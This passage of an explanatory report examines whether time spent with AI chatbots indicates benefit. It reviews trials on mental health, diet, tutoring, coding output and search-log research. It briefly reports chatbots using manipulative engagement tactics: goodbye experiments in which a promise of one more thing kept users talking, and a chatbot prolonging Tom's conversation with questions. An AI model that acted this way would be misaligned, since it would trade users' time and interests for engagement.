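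*Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, 2026) compared 112 users of another mental-health app, Mental, by the length and timing of their sessions, and found a different pattern. Users with short, evenly spaced sessions had the most anxiety, averaging 10.0 on a scale from 0 to 21, while those with long, clustered sessions averaged 2.7. McAlister measured symptoms only once, so the likeliest explanation may be that people who feel anxious every day have more reason to open the app regularly. A company relying on these figures would see steady use as a warning sign, while Slingshot treats people coming back the next day as a sign of success. Wolfe and colleagues themselves caution against using session counts as the main measure of engagement.

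### A diet chatbot that people used on more days

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more capable chatbot would help people eat better. For seven weeks, 81 people kept a food diary and used one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The basic version gave standard summaries of what they had eaten. The second used a language model to reword these summaries and make them more varied. The full version also offered counselling about problems such as eating more under stress.

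People with the basic chatbot used it on 5.3 days in the first week and 4.4 in the last. With the full version, use rose from 4.9 days to 5.1, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The number of messages fell by more than half in every group.

Health did not clearly improve. Calorie intake in the full group moved 3.3 percentage points closer to people's targets, compared with 0.6 points in the basic group, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Of the 18 comparisons between pairs of groups on calories and five nutrients, only one was significant, and about one would be expected by chance alone. Positive mood in the full group was the same at the end as at the start, and mood did not differ significantly between the groups.

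This result is a reason not to count days of use as success, but it doesn't prove that the extra days were worthless. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in diet. The full chatbot also offered counselling every Friday, which may have prompted some of the extra use. The researchers paid participants with vouchers and asked them all to use the chatbot at least five times a week, which left little room for a better product to attract more use. Some participants found the counselling too generic, so better counselling might have done more for their health.

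### Is heavy use an addiction?

To establish an addiction, clinicians look beyond heavy use and attachment for a loss of control, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down, and for use that continues despite serious harm. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for half an hour at work against their own wishes may fit these criteria better than someone who talks to one for two hours every evening and sleeps well. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found too little evidence to establish a distinct addiction to chatbots.

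The trials fit that conclusion. After a week of daily conversations with ChatGPT, people in the MIT trial averaged 1.45 on the dependence scale, where 1 is the lowest score. Kirk and colleagues point out that severely addicted people keep pursuing something that damages their lives, whereas the average person in their trial got no measurable benefit but came to little harm. They also found that the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, whereas addictions usually worsen as the dose increases.

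However, an average can hide a small group in serious trouble. OpenAI found that emotionally expressive conversations made up a large share of use for only a few of its heaviest voice users, who were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Trials of the general public will include few people like them. Compulsive chatbot use may also not be a distinct condition. It may stem from depression or be part of a person's compulsive internet use in general, in which case treating the underlying problem might help more than a diagnosis specific to chatbots.

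The lack of a diagnosis for chatbot addiction is little reassurance for companies. Allcott and colleagues found that people wanted to use social media less, and this finding didn't depend on showing that any of them were addicted. The same test would work for chatbots.

### What the randomised evidence supports

Some trials suggest that a chatbot designed for therapy can improve health. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* describes a trial of Therabot by researchers at Dartmouth, in which the treatment group received prompts to use the chatbot every day for 30 days. A good result in such a trial is a reason to offer people that chatbot, but it can't show that talking to it for longer would have helped them more, because the researchers did not assign different amounts of use within the treatment group.

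The experiment by Zhao and colleagues came closest to randomising the amount of use. Two weeks without AI assistants made participants slightly less lonely. Most of them had used ChatGPT for productivity, so they aren't representative of people who rely on a companion or therapy app.

Other trials changed the product. An expressive voice increased the minutes people spent with a chatbot without making them worse off. People used a full diet chatbot on more days, but their diet and mood did not clearly improve. A warm personality increased attachment and the desire for more AI companionship, but did not improve emotional or social health. In the goodbye experiments, a promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation without making it more enjoyable. Together these results support only the narrow conclusion that companies can increase use or attachment without detectably improving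 health. None of the trials followed people for longer than eight weeks, and none establishes that spending more minutes with the same chatbot makes the average user healthier or lonelier.

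## Does more use mean more learning or more finished work?

Learning and finished work are easier to check than well-being. Researchers can take the chatbot away and test people, or count the programs that developers release. The results are often much weaker than those recorded while people were using AI.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. During four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, the researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise with no AI, with GPT Base or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base offered OpenAI's GPT-4 through an interface like ChatGPT's. GPT Tutor used the same model but followed instructions, written with help from teachers, to guide students without giving them the answer. After the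 practice period, everyone took an exam without AI.

In the table, 100 is the average score of the classes without AI. The figures are calculated from percentages in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Group | Score while practising | Score in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students who used GPT Base did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had AI, even though their practice scores had made the tool look like a success. They had probably taken answers from it instead of practising the steps they would need on their own.

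GPT Tutor avoided almost all of this harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, gives exam effects of −0.19 SD for GPT Base and −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor. But there is no sign that GPT Tutor taught students anything extra. Students who used it scored more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, then did no better in the exam.

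The exam tested students soon after they practised, so it didn't measure what they remembered at the end of the year. GPT-4 also made more maths mistakes than current models do. A more accurate model might explain the steps better, but it would give students less reason to check its answers.

People solving logic puzzles showed a similar gap between practice and later performance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), they worked through three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had requested help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomised the cost of AI help, not who used it, so weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. But people who used AI also did worse in the third phase than their second-phase results would have suggested, and differences between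 the two groups can't explain that.

### A tutor that taught more in less time

A different experiment found that students can learn more from an AI tutor than from a good class. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 Harvard physics undergraduates over two consecutive weeks. Each student learned one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, from an AI tutor and the other in class. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback.

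Students learned more from the tutor than from the class, according to tests taken immediately after the lessons. Their median gain with the tutor was more than twice as large, and they spent a median of 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with 60 in the class. A company that judged the lessons by minutes of use would have preferred the class.

The tutor encouraged students to think about a problem and try it before it revealed the answer, according to the broadcaster KQED. Students worked through the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use there. GPT Base had no such lesson plan and would give students the answer on request.

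These features may explain why Kestin's tutor did better than GPT Base, but GPT Tutor had some of them too and didn't raise exam scores. The results may differ partly because Kestin and colleagues replaced a whole lesson on new material, while Bastani and colleagues added AI to practice on topics that a teacher had covered. Harvard undergraduates may also be better than high-school students at learning from a tutor without supervision.

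The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is the better evidence about design because both groups had the same model, school and exam. But unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on what teachers knew about the problems, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered.

Human supervision is another possible safeguard. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial on the British maths platform Eedi, human tutors checked each message from Google's LearnLM model before students saw it. They approved the vast majority without edits. Students helped by LearnLM solved about 66% of problems on later topics, compared with 61% for students helped by human tutors alone. The researchers say they would need to follow students for several months, with outside exams, to find out whether such gains last.

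### Learning on the job

Experienced adults can also learn less from a task when they finish it with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code using Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

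The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of them spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. For this kind of task, they learned less without clearly saving time.

How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it about concepts, or to explain the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. These groups were very small and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway. The main result is more reliable because the researchers randomised access to AI. It also goes against the commercial interest of a company selling a coding assistant.

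Students may be making the same trade in their homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses records from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, and concludes that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. The study was not a randomised trial, and four of its authors work for McGraw Hill. FutureEd cautions that a single working paper doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much it harms their learning.

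If the conclusion is right, less time on a problem meant less learning for these students, while Kestin's students learned more in less time. The difference may be that a well-planned tutor can cut the time a student spends waiting for the rest of the class, whereas a chatbot that supplies the answer cuts the time the student spends working it out.

### How little of the research can test cause and effect

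Most studies of AI in education can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between students. A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could, as Schwartz reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The evidence is growing quickly. According to AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), there were 20 such studies in March. The March edition found no studies of students using AI in American schools that met its standard, and the new edition added five. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that students did better while they had AI, but the effects were mixed once they lost it. Tools with guardrails looked more promising, which fits the difference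 between GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

The benefits are clearer for teachers. Meltzer (2026) reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* that AI tools can save teachers time and help them give better feedback. But students who know their teacher used AI can become less motivated, so the time a teacher saves is a poor measure of how much the class benefits.

Other summaries of the research are much more positive, but they may not deserve much weight. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Combining studies makes an estimate more precise but can't correct a mistake that the studies share. For example, if the students in every study still had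 a chatbot when they were tested, the average result would be little evidence of what they had learned.

### More code, but not as much more software

At work, getting the task done usually matters more than whether people could have done it unaided. But finishing one part of a job faster doesn't mean the whole job gets done faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this across the stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and records of their AI use.

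A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main version. A release is a version that the developers make available to others. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
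| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A company that counted lines of code would have reported a gain of more than 1,600%.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, so the estimates could partly reflect how busy they were. To address this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the previous year because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than their matches' before adoption, and the effects grew around major model launches.

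Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily extra code can replace this human effort, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that it replaces very little. If $X$ is the amount of code reaching a stage and $H$ is the human effort available there, a simple version of their model is

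$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is the stage's output. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an assumption for illustration. Suppose that $X$, $H$ and $Y$ all start at 1 and human effort stays the same.

| Code reaching the stage | Output of the stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
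| Unlimited | 1.26 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. To raise output much further, the company would need more reviewers, or AI that could do some of the reviewing.

More releases didn't lead people to use more software. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Judging by ratings or downloads, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. A larger share of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

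The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data don't show which explanation is right. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where a program with ten users might save each an hour a day. Quartz (2026) adds that developers may release code weeks or months after writing it, and that agents that can work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the gap between commits and releases could close with time.

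### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double developers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met its target, as the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

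The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain from AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no obvious fall in quality, but this is a rough check because developers can only undo mistakes that someone has noticed.

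He and colleagues estimate that AI use itself raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI. They regard the estimate as an upper bound for the industry, since the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

Developers who used AI more had larger gains in output. Those in the top quarter of AI use roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. This could be because practice makes the tools more useful, but developers with more code to write will also use AI more. For that reason, He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

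Total use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the same months. Some of the spending came from developers who were new to the tool or switching from another one. Even so, measuring the company's output by its AI use would have overstated the gain more than tenfold.

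The extra code also gave each reviewer about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company increasingly relied on AI to review them. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to be merged into the main version after their first human review than others of similar size by the same developer.

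Twice as many changes may justify the reviewers' extra work, but the company's target measured neither that work nor what customers received. The increase in pull requests is close to the one Demirer and colleagues found, so it could have come with a much smaller increase in finished products.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists describe a similar bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the researchers surveyed reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

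Suppose a laboratory comes up with six hypotheses a month and can test six. If AI helps it come up with ten, it can still test only six, and the backlog grows by four a month. The laboratory can still gain if it picks the best six. But the scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, so they may not be using the wider choice to attempt more ambitious work. They also spent substantial time checking what AI produced.

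The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Quartz reports that in a trial by the AI evaluation group METR, software developers using early-2025 tools believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools. The scientists' estimate could be right, but Codreanu and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, didn't time the same work with and without AI.

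In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) quotes Codreanu saying that "discovery is still constrained" by tasks that AI may not yet do well. Physical experiments are one example. A biologist who drafts a research plan in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the cells to grow.

### From workplaces and classrooms to consumer products

The studies of developers and scientists concern work. Demirer and colleagues' data cover public GitHub projects, some written for fun, but the tools are for programming, not general use. Kestin's tutor and LearnLM served particular courses. Of the products in these experiments, GPT Base is the closest to what a consumer gets, because it imitated ChatGPT and had no lesson plan. The ALEKS analysis is also relevant, since students doing homework can use any chatbot.

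Workplaces can more easily notice when AI has moved work elsewhere. At the software company, the extra code produced a queue of pull requests, and the reviewers could complain. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement often has no reviewer, so a wrong answer may never be checked.

Time spent doesn't show which of these users benefited. A company trying to increase it would have rejected Kestin's tutor. A company trying to reduce it might have chosen a chatbot that does students' homework, and would have misjudged the developers who got more from AI as they used it more. None of the studies randomly assigned some people to use the same product for longer, so they can't show how an extra hour would affect any of these users.

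Usage records are especially poor evidence of whether people are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records mostly capture people using skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure new skills but only for small groups. A senior programmer and a trainee could send AI the same request for a routine function and receive the same code. The senior programmer would lose little by not practising the task again, but the trainee might never learn to do it.

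## Can usage data tell a useful rabbit hole from a distraction?

A rabbit hole is a long, unplanned run of linked questions or pages. Priya and Tom each went down one, and counting their minutes and messages can't show which of them benefited. A fuller log also records what people typed, in what order, and how long they paused. Search companies have kept such logs for years, so much of the research on telling one long session from another comes from work on search engines.

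### Exploring and struggling

People who make many searches in a row may be getting interested in a subject or failing to find something. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, tried to tell these apart in Bing's logs from March 2013. Crowd workers read 3,000 sessions, each with at least three different searches on one subject, along with the pages people had opened. They labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring, an open-ended search to learn about several sides of a subject, and 36% as struggling, meaning the person had difficulty finding what they needed. They judged that in another 23%, the person was exploring but had trouble with part of the subject.

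The number of searches in a session was almost no help in telling exploring sessions from struggling ones. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different searches and struggling ones 4.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One struggling searcher made four searches over 35 minutes, trying to find out whether the same tax software would work for more than one year. An exploring searcher also made four, beginning with career advice and ending by looking up what a résumé is.

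The wording of the searches was more useful. Hassan and colleagues compared each search with the first one in the session, ignoring common words such as "what" and "is":

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{number of words the two searches share}}{\text{number of different words in the two searches combined}}$$

"Career development advice" and "professional career advice" share two of their four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The search about résumés shares no words with the first one and scores 0. The full method also counts misspellings and words with similar meanings. Similarity fell as exploring sessions went on but stayed higher in struggling sessions, because people kept rewording the same request.

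Explorers also clicked on more results per search later in the session and generally spent longer on the pages they opened. People searching for travel or entertainment were more often exploring, while those looking for software or downloads were more likely to be struggling.

A classifier trained on these signals matched the judges' labels for 81.7% of sessions. Hassan and colleagues counted mixed sessions as exploring for this test, so labelling every session "exploring" would have been right 64% of the time. The classifier reached 80.4% after three searches, early enough for a search engine to offer help before the person gave up.

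The judges often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each picked 64% of sessions at random to label as exploring, they would agree on 54% of sessions. At that labelling rate, a kappa of 0.59 corresponds to agreement on about 81% of sessions, so the classifier matched the judges' consensus about as often as the judges matched one another. A modern language model might do better with the same logs, but this would be hard to prove with labels this uncertain.

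### What an 18% error rate means

If the mixed sessions count as struggling instead, people struggled in about 60% of long sessions. Suppose a company has 1,000 long sessions, 600 struggling and 400 exploring. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume its classifier mislabels the same share of each kind, 18%.

| | Labelled exploring | Labelled struggling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really exploring | 328 | 72 | 400 |
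| Really struggling | 108 | 492 | 600 |
| Total | 436 | 564 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 436 sessions as exploring, but in 108 of them (25%) the user is struggling. That share depends heavily on how common exploring is. If users were exploring in only 100 of the 1,000 sessions, the same classifier would label 244 as exploring and be wrong about 162 of them, or two thirds.

The company can still estimate the overall share of exploring sessions quite well, even though it can't be sure about any one of them. If $q$ is the share labelled exploring and $e$ is the error rate, the true share is

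$$\pi=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}=\frac{0.436-0.18}{0.64}=0.40$$

This correction works only while the error rate stays the same, and a redesign can change it. Suppose a search engine starts suggesting loosely related searches to people who can't find what they want. Some of them click on the suggestions, which makes their searches more varied, and the classifier now mislabels 30% of struggling sessions instead of 18%. It labels 508 sessions as exploring, and the formula, which still assumes 18%, puts the true share at 51%, even though just as many people are struggling as before. A team that kept every change that raised this figure would end up keeping changes that make struggling look like exploring, so it would need to check the labels by hand after each redesign.

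### Struggles that end in success

Some people who struggle with a search find what they came for. In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) studied nearly 7.5 million struggling searches on Bing from one week in June 2014. In these, the person searched at least three times for something and either clicked on nothing after the first two attempts or left every page within ten seconds. The researchers counted about 40% as successful because the person clicked on a result after the last attempt and then did nothing else on Bing for at least 30 seconds.

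One person wanted to watch the US Open golf tournament. Their first two searches were too general, and the third had the wrong year. For the fourth, they dropped the year, added "watch" and "streaming", and clicked on a page that advertised free live video. The log would have the same gap after that click whether they spent the rest of the morning watching golf or gave up because the video didn't work.

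Odijk and colleagues checked the measure by showing judges 175 pairs of sessions that began with the same search, one successful by the 30-second rule and one not. In the 142 pairs where most judges agreed on an answer, the majority picked the session that was successful by the rule 68% of the time, picked the other one 25% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. If the judges were right, the rule is better than chance but makes many mistakes.

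Hassan and colleagues' judges saw only the search logs, so they couldn't be sure whether a session had helped the searcher. They rated more than three quarters of exploring sessions as successful, meaning the person seemed to have found the information. But someone who reads five pages of career advice might get a better job or forget all of it, and the log would look the same. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier may have learned what the judges paid attention to instead of the searcher's true situation. They suggest asking people about their searches at the time.

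Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving searcher struggle detection via the reversal theory*, describe someone who looked for marriage proposal ideas on Pinterest, a site for finding and saving pictures. This person went through more than 900 results and saved 27. They said in a survey that they had enjoyed it throughout, although their activity might look like a desperate search. Another user made over twenty searches for curly hair dye without finding anything satisfactory.

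Luo and colleagues explain the difference with a psychological theory in which people switch between serious and playful states. Effort that frustrates someone with a job to finish can be fun for someone who is browsing. When the researchers adjusted their measures of effort for this, several existing methods of detecting struggles became about 5% more accurate.

### Where distraction fits

The labels "exploring" and "struggling" only make sense if the person is looking for something. Tom had his answer after one message, and the rest of his conversation wandered from eggs to his cooking habits to whatever the chatbot asked about next. A classifier that relied on changes in wording would probably label him as exploring, because his later messages had little in common with his first. Someone who watched one cat video after another could be just as distracted as Tom while staying on the same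 subject.

Studies of Wikipedia also show that the length and click pattern of a session reveal little about its usefulness. Piccardi, Gerlach and West (2022), in *Going Down the Rabbit Hole*, defined a rabbit hole as a visit with a chain of at least nine clicks from one article to the next. They found 8.97 million in four weeks on the English Wikipedia, 0.24% of all visits. Half of these lasted more than 16 minutes, and the median one covered 18 pages.

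Readers in these long visits tended to stay close to the subject of the first article. The most common path, which readers took 850 times, ran through Britain's prime ministers from Winston Churchill to Boris Johnson. Some of those readers may have been revising for an exam, and others clicking "next" because they couldn't sleep. On phones, rabbit holes made up 0.34% of visits that began at 3 a.m., twice the share at 3 p.m. This could be because tired people drift from article to article, or because people have more free time at night to read about things that interest them.

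Psychologists have tried to sort readers by their style of curiosity. *Hunters, busybodies and the knowledge network building associated with deprivation curiosity* (Lydon-Staley, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had 149 people browse Wikipedia for 15 minutes a day over 21 days, then mapped how closely related each person's articles were. "Hunters" read closely connected articles, while "busybodies" moved between subjects with little in common. *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership* (Zhou, Patankar and colleagues, 2024) found both styles among 482,760 users of Wikipedia's app in 14 languages. It also found evidence of a third style, the "dancer", who makes creative leaps between separate fields.

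The evidence doesn't support the idea that hunters are learning and busybodies are wasting time. Hunting was associated with an unpleasant feeling of missing knowledge, and earlier research found no link between that kind of curiosity and well-being. Enjoying new ideas for their own sake is associated with higher well-being. In the 149-person study, people who browsed more repetitively reported more anxiety and low mood. Zhou and colleagues also linked broad reading to higher well-being across whole populations, though such a comparison can't show that it benefits any individual.

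*Boredom and curiosity* (2024) interprets the behaviour of the 149 readers differently, attributing broad browsing mainly to boredom and focused browsing to curiosity. Reading out of boredom can still be useful, since a bored person may come across something they would never have looked for. If researchers can attribute the same pattern of clicks to either motive, a company can't safely infer a user's motive from the pattern alone.

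### Why people keep watching similar things

People can also stay on a subject because they have just been thinking about it. Woolley and Sharif (2022) studied this in a series of experiments in *Down a Rabbit Hole*. In an article for the NZ Herald, they describe giving people either one music video or five, then a choice between another video and a work-related task. People who had watched five were 10% more likely to choose another video than people who had watched one. In a different experiment, everyone watched the same two videos, and people who saw them labelled "educational videos" were 21% more likely to choose another related one than people who didn't see that label.

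Woolley's explanation is that each similar video brings the category to mind, so people expect to enjoy more of it (Fleischman, 2021, *Pictures, videos can send viewers down a 'rabbit hole'*). A break weakened the effect. People asked two days later what they wanted to watch tended to choose something completely different.

A viewer's choice of a sixth music video is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting interest in music than it seems. It also isn't evidence of harm, because the viewer may enjoy the sixth video as much as they expected to. A log could help separate momentum from interest if it recorded whether people returned to the subject days later without a prompt. This measure would still miss people like Priya, who got what she needed in one evening.

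The effect may be weaker in a text chat. In *The Psychology Behind Online Rabbit Holes* (Bawa and Pelaez-Martinez, 2023), Woolley and Sharif said that it probably depends partly on how immersive video is, and that they didn't find it with standalone short stories. They also said they measured stopping in the study only as a switch to another kind of content or activity. At home, people often stop to sleep or do chores.

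Whether a rabbit hole is a distraction depends on what else the person could have done with the time. Twenty minutes of reading about prime ministers does little harm on a train, but more the night before a chemistry exam. In the music video experiment, the researchers knew what the alternative was. A usage log records only what people did in the app, so a company would have to guess at the alternative, perhaps from the time of day or a calendar.

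### Signs of learning within a session

In *Lessons from the Journey*, Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues (2014) examined 26.4 million sessions on a popular search engine from February 2013. They used phrases such as "how to" and "what is" to identify people who wanted to learn how to do something or to learn about something. Only about 3% of sessions qualified. Their median length was 10 minutes for learning how to do something and 17 minutes for learning about something, compared with 43 seconds for all other sessions.

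The researchers then looked for changes within each session. They scored each search by its hardest word, basing difficulty on the age at which native English speakers usually learn the word. The scores rose as sessions went on, and rose faster in the learning sessions. The number of different websites in the results also increased, which earlier research had linked to expertise.

These changes partly lasted. When people's searches became more difficult during a session, their next session on the same task also tended to start with harder words than they had used before. This increase was significantly larger than after sessions with no such gain. Many of the new words seem to have come from people's reading, since nearly half appeared on pages they had just visited.

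A search engine might record Priya's queries changing from "irregular heartbeat" to "atrial fibrillation anticoagulant". That is good evidence that she has come across the medical terms, but she could have copied them from a page without understanding them. People also need more precise words as they narrow a search to a particular fact, whether or not they will remember it. Eickhoff and colleagues inferred learning from changes like these and didn't test what anyone knew.

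They also trained a program to predict which page visits would be followed by both harder words and a wider range of websites. It did fairly well on a balanced test set, with an F1 score of 0.76. (F1 combines the share of such visits the program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) The most promising pages were slightly more difficult than the words the person was already using. This plausibly describes good reading material, but a company that ranked pages this way would be optimising for harder vocabulary, and people can pick up jargon without learning much else.

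This signal is probably weaker still in a chatbot conversation. The chatbot introduces the technical terms itself, often in answer to a question about something else, and the user has to repeat them to ask what they mean.

### Reading whole conversations

Chatbot conversations have a big advantage over search logs because people often explain what they want in full sentences, and the company has both sides of the exchange. The company can give a language model a transcript and a written definition, such as what counts as a novice, and ask it to choose a label. The model can label thousands of conversations this way, producing figures that would take a team of human readers months to compile.

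Microsoft used this method for its Copilot labels, including the satisfaction scores. Another label records whether a conversation involves knowledge work, such as designing software or planning a business.

None of these labels directly measures progress. A company could define progress by how the user's messages build on the replies. Suppose Priya asks what atrial fibrillation is, then why an irregular heartbeat could cause a stroke, and then whether the blood thinner will fix her heart rhythm. Her follow-up questions build on what she has just learned. The last one also reveals a misunderstanding that the chatbot can correct, because the drug prevents clots but doesn't restore the rhythm. A struggling user might instead repeat the original request, complain that the answer is wrong or paste the same error message again.

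Tom's messages do neither, because most of them answer the chatbot's questions. So a classifier could also record who introduced each new subject. If Priya raised 17 of hers and Tom raised only the first of his, this would distinguish their conversations even though both have the same number of minutes and messages. But it would also penalise a good tutor. Kestin's physics tutor had students attempt each problem before it revealed the answer, so they too would have spent much of the lesson responding to the chatbot. To tell these students from Tom, the classifier would have to consider that they came for a lesson and he came for a cooking time.

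### How to check the labels

The usual way to validate such a classifier is to have people label a sample of conversations using the same definitions, then compare their labels with the model's. The company needs the error rate for each label as well as the overall accuracy. If 5% of conversations were like Tom's, a model that never used the label "distraction" would be 95% accurate but would find none of them. The company also needs to check languages and topics separately, because a model may misread some more often than others. Microsoft's account of its findings doesn't include error rates for its labels.

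Agreement with human readers shows that the model interprets transcripts much as people do, but both could be wrong. Someone who writes "thanks, that's great" may be delighted, or may be politely ending a conversation that didn't help. Factual mistakes are a more serious problem. If the chatbot tells Priya something false about her medicine and the labelling model has learned the same error, it will mark her question as answered. An ordinary reader might also miss the mistake, but a cardiologist would probably catch it.

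A better check is to ask a sample of users what they came for and whether they got it, then see how often the labels match their answers. For example, the Pinterest user with 900 results appeared from the log to be having far more trouble than they felt they were. When users came to learn something or finish a piece of work, their answers also need checking against a test or the finished product.

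Much of the benefit or harm of a conversation also comes after the transcript ends. Priya explains her condition to her husband, and someone else sends the letter to their landlord and waits for a reply. Tom is tired at work the next day. The company sees none of this unless the user mentions it later. Agents are a partial exception because they carry out some of the work. A coding agent's log can show whether the program ran and passed its tests, but not whether anybody used it.

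### The cost in privacy

A transcript reveals far more about Priya than a count of minutes does, including her diagnosis, her medicine and perhaps her fears about having a stroke. The labels can be sensitive too, since "heart disease, novice, anxious" would interest an insurer or an employer. With a language model, fewer employees need to read the conversations, but a program still has to process them, and the company has to decide how long to keep the results.

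Companies can reduce the privacy risk by removing names, deleting transcripts after labelling them and keeping only totals for large groups. Microsoft says the conversations it analysed were anonymous and contained no personal information. Piccardi and colleagues worked with similarly private reading records. They discarded locations and internet addresses and left out countries with very few page views.

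This protection makes it harder to measure benefit. To find out whether Priya can still explain her condition a month later, a company has to know how to contact her and which conversation was hers. It can't link truly anonymous records to a later quiz or survey. It would have to ask people for permission beforehand, and those who agree may discuss less private matters than those who refuse.

The company can estimate what share of long conversations are exploring by reading only a random sample of them. If the true share is 40% and every label is correct, a sample of 1,000 conversations would give an estimate within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. With the 18% error rate from the earlier example, the margin after correction grows to nearly 5 points, and the company would need about 2,500 conversations to get it back to 3. Less accurate labels therefore mean less privacy, because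 the company must read more people's conversations to get an equally precise estimate.

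## Do ratings, return visits or surveys measure benefit better than time?

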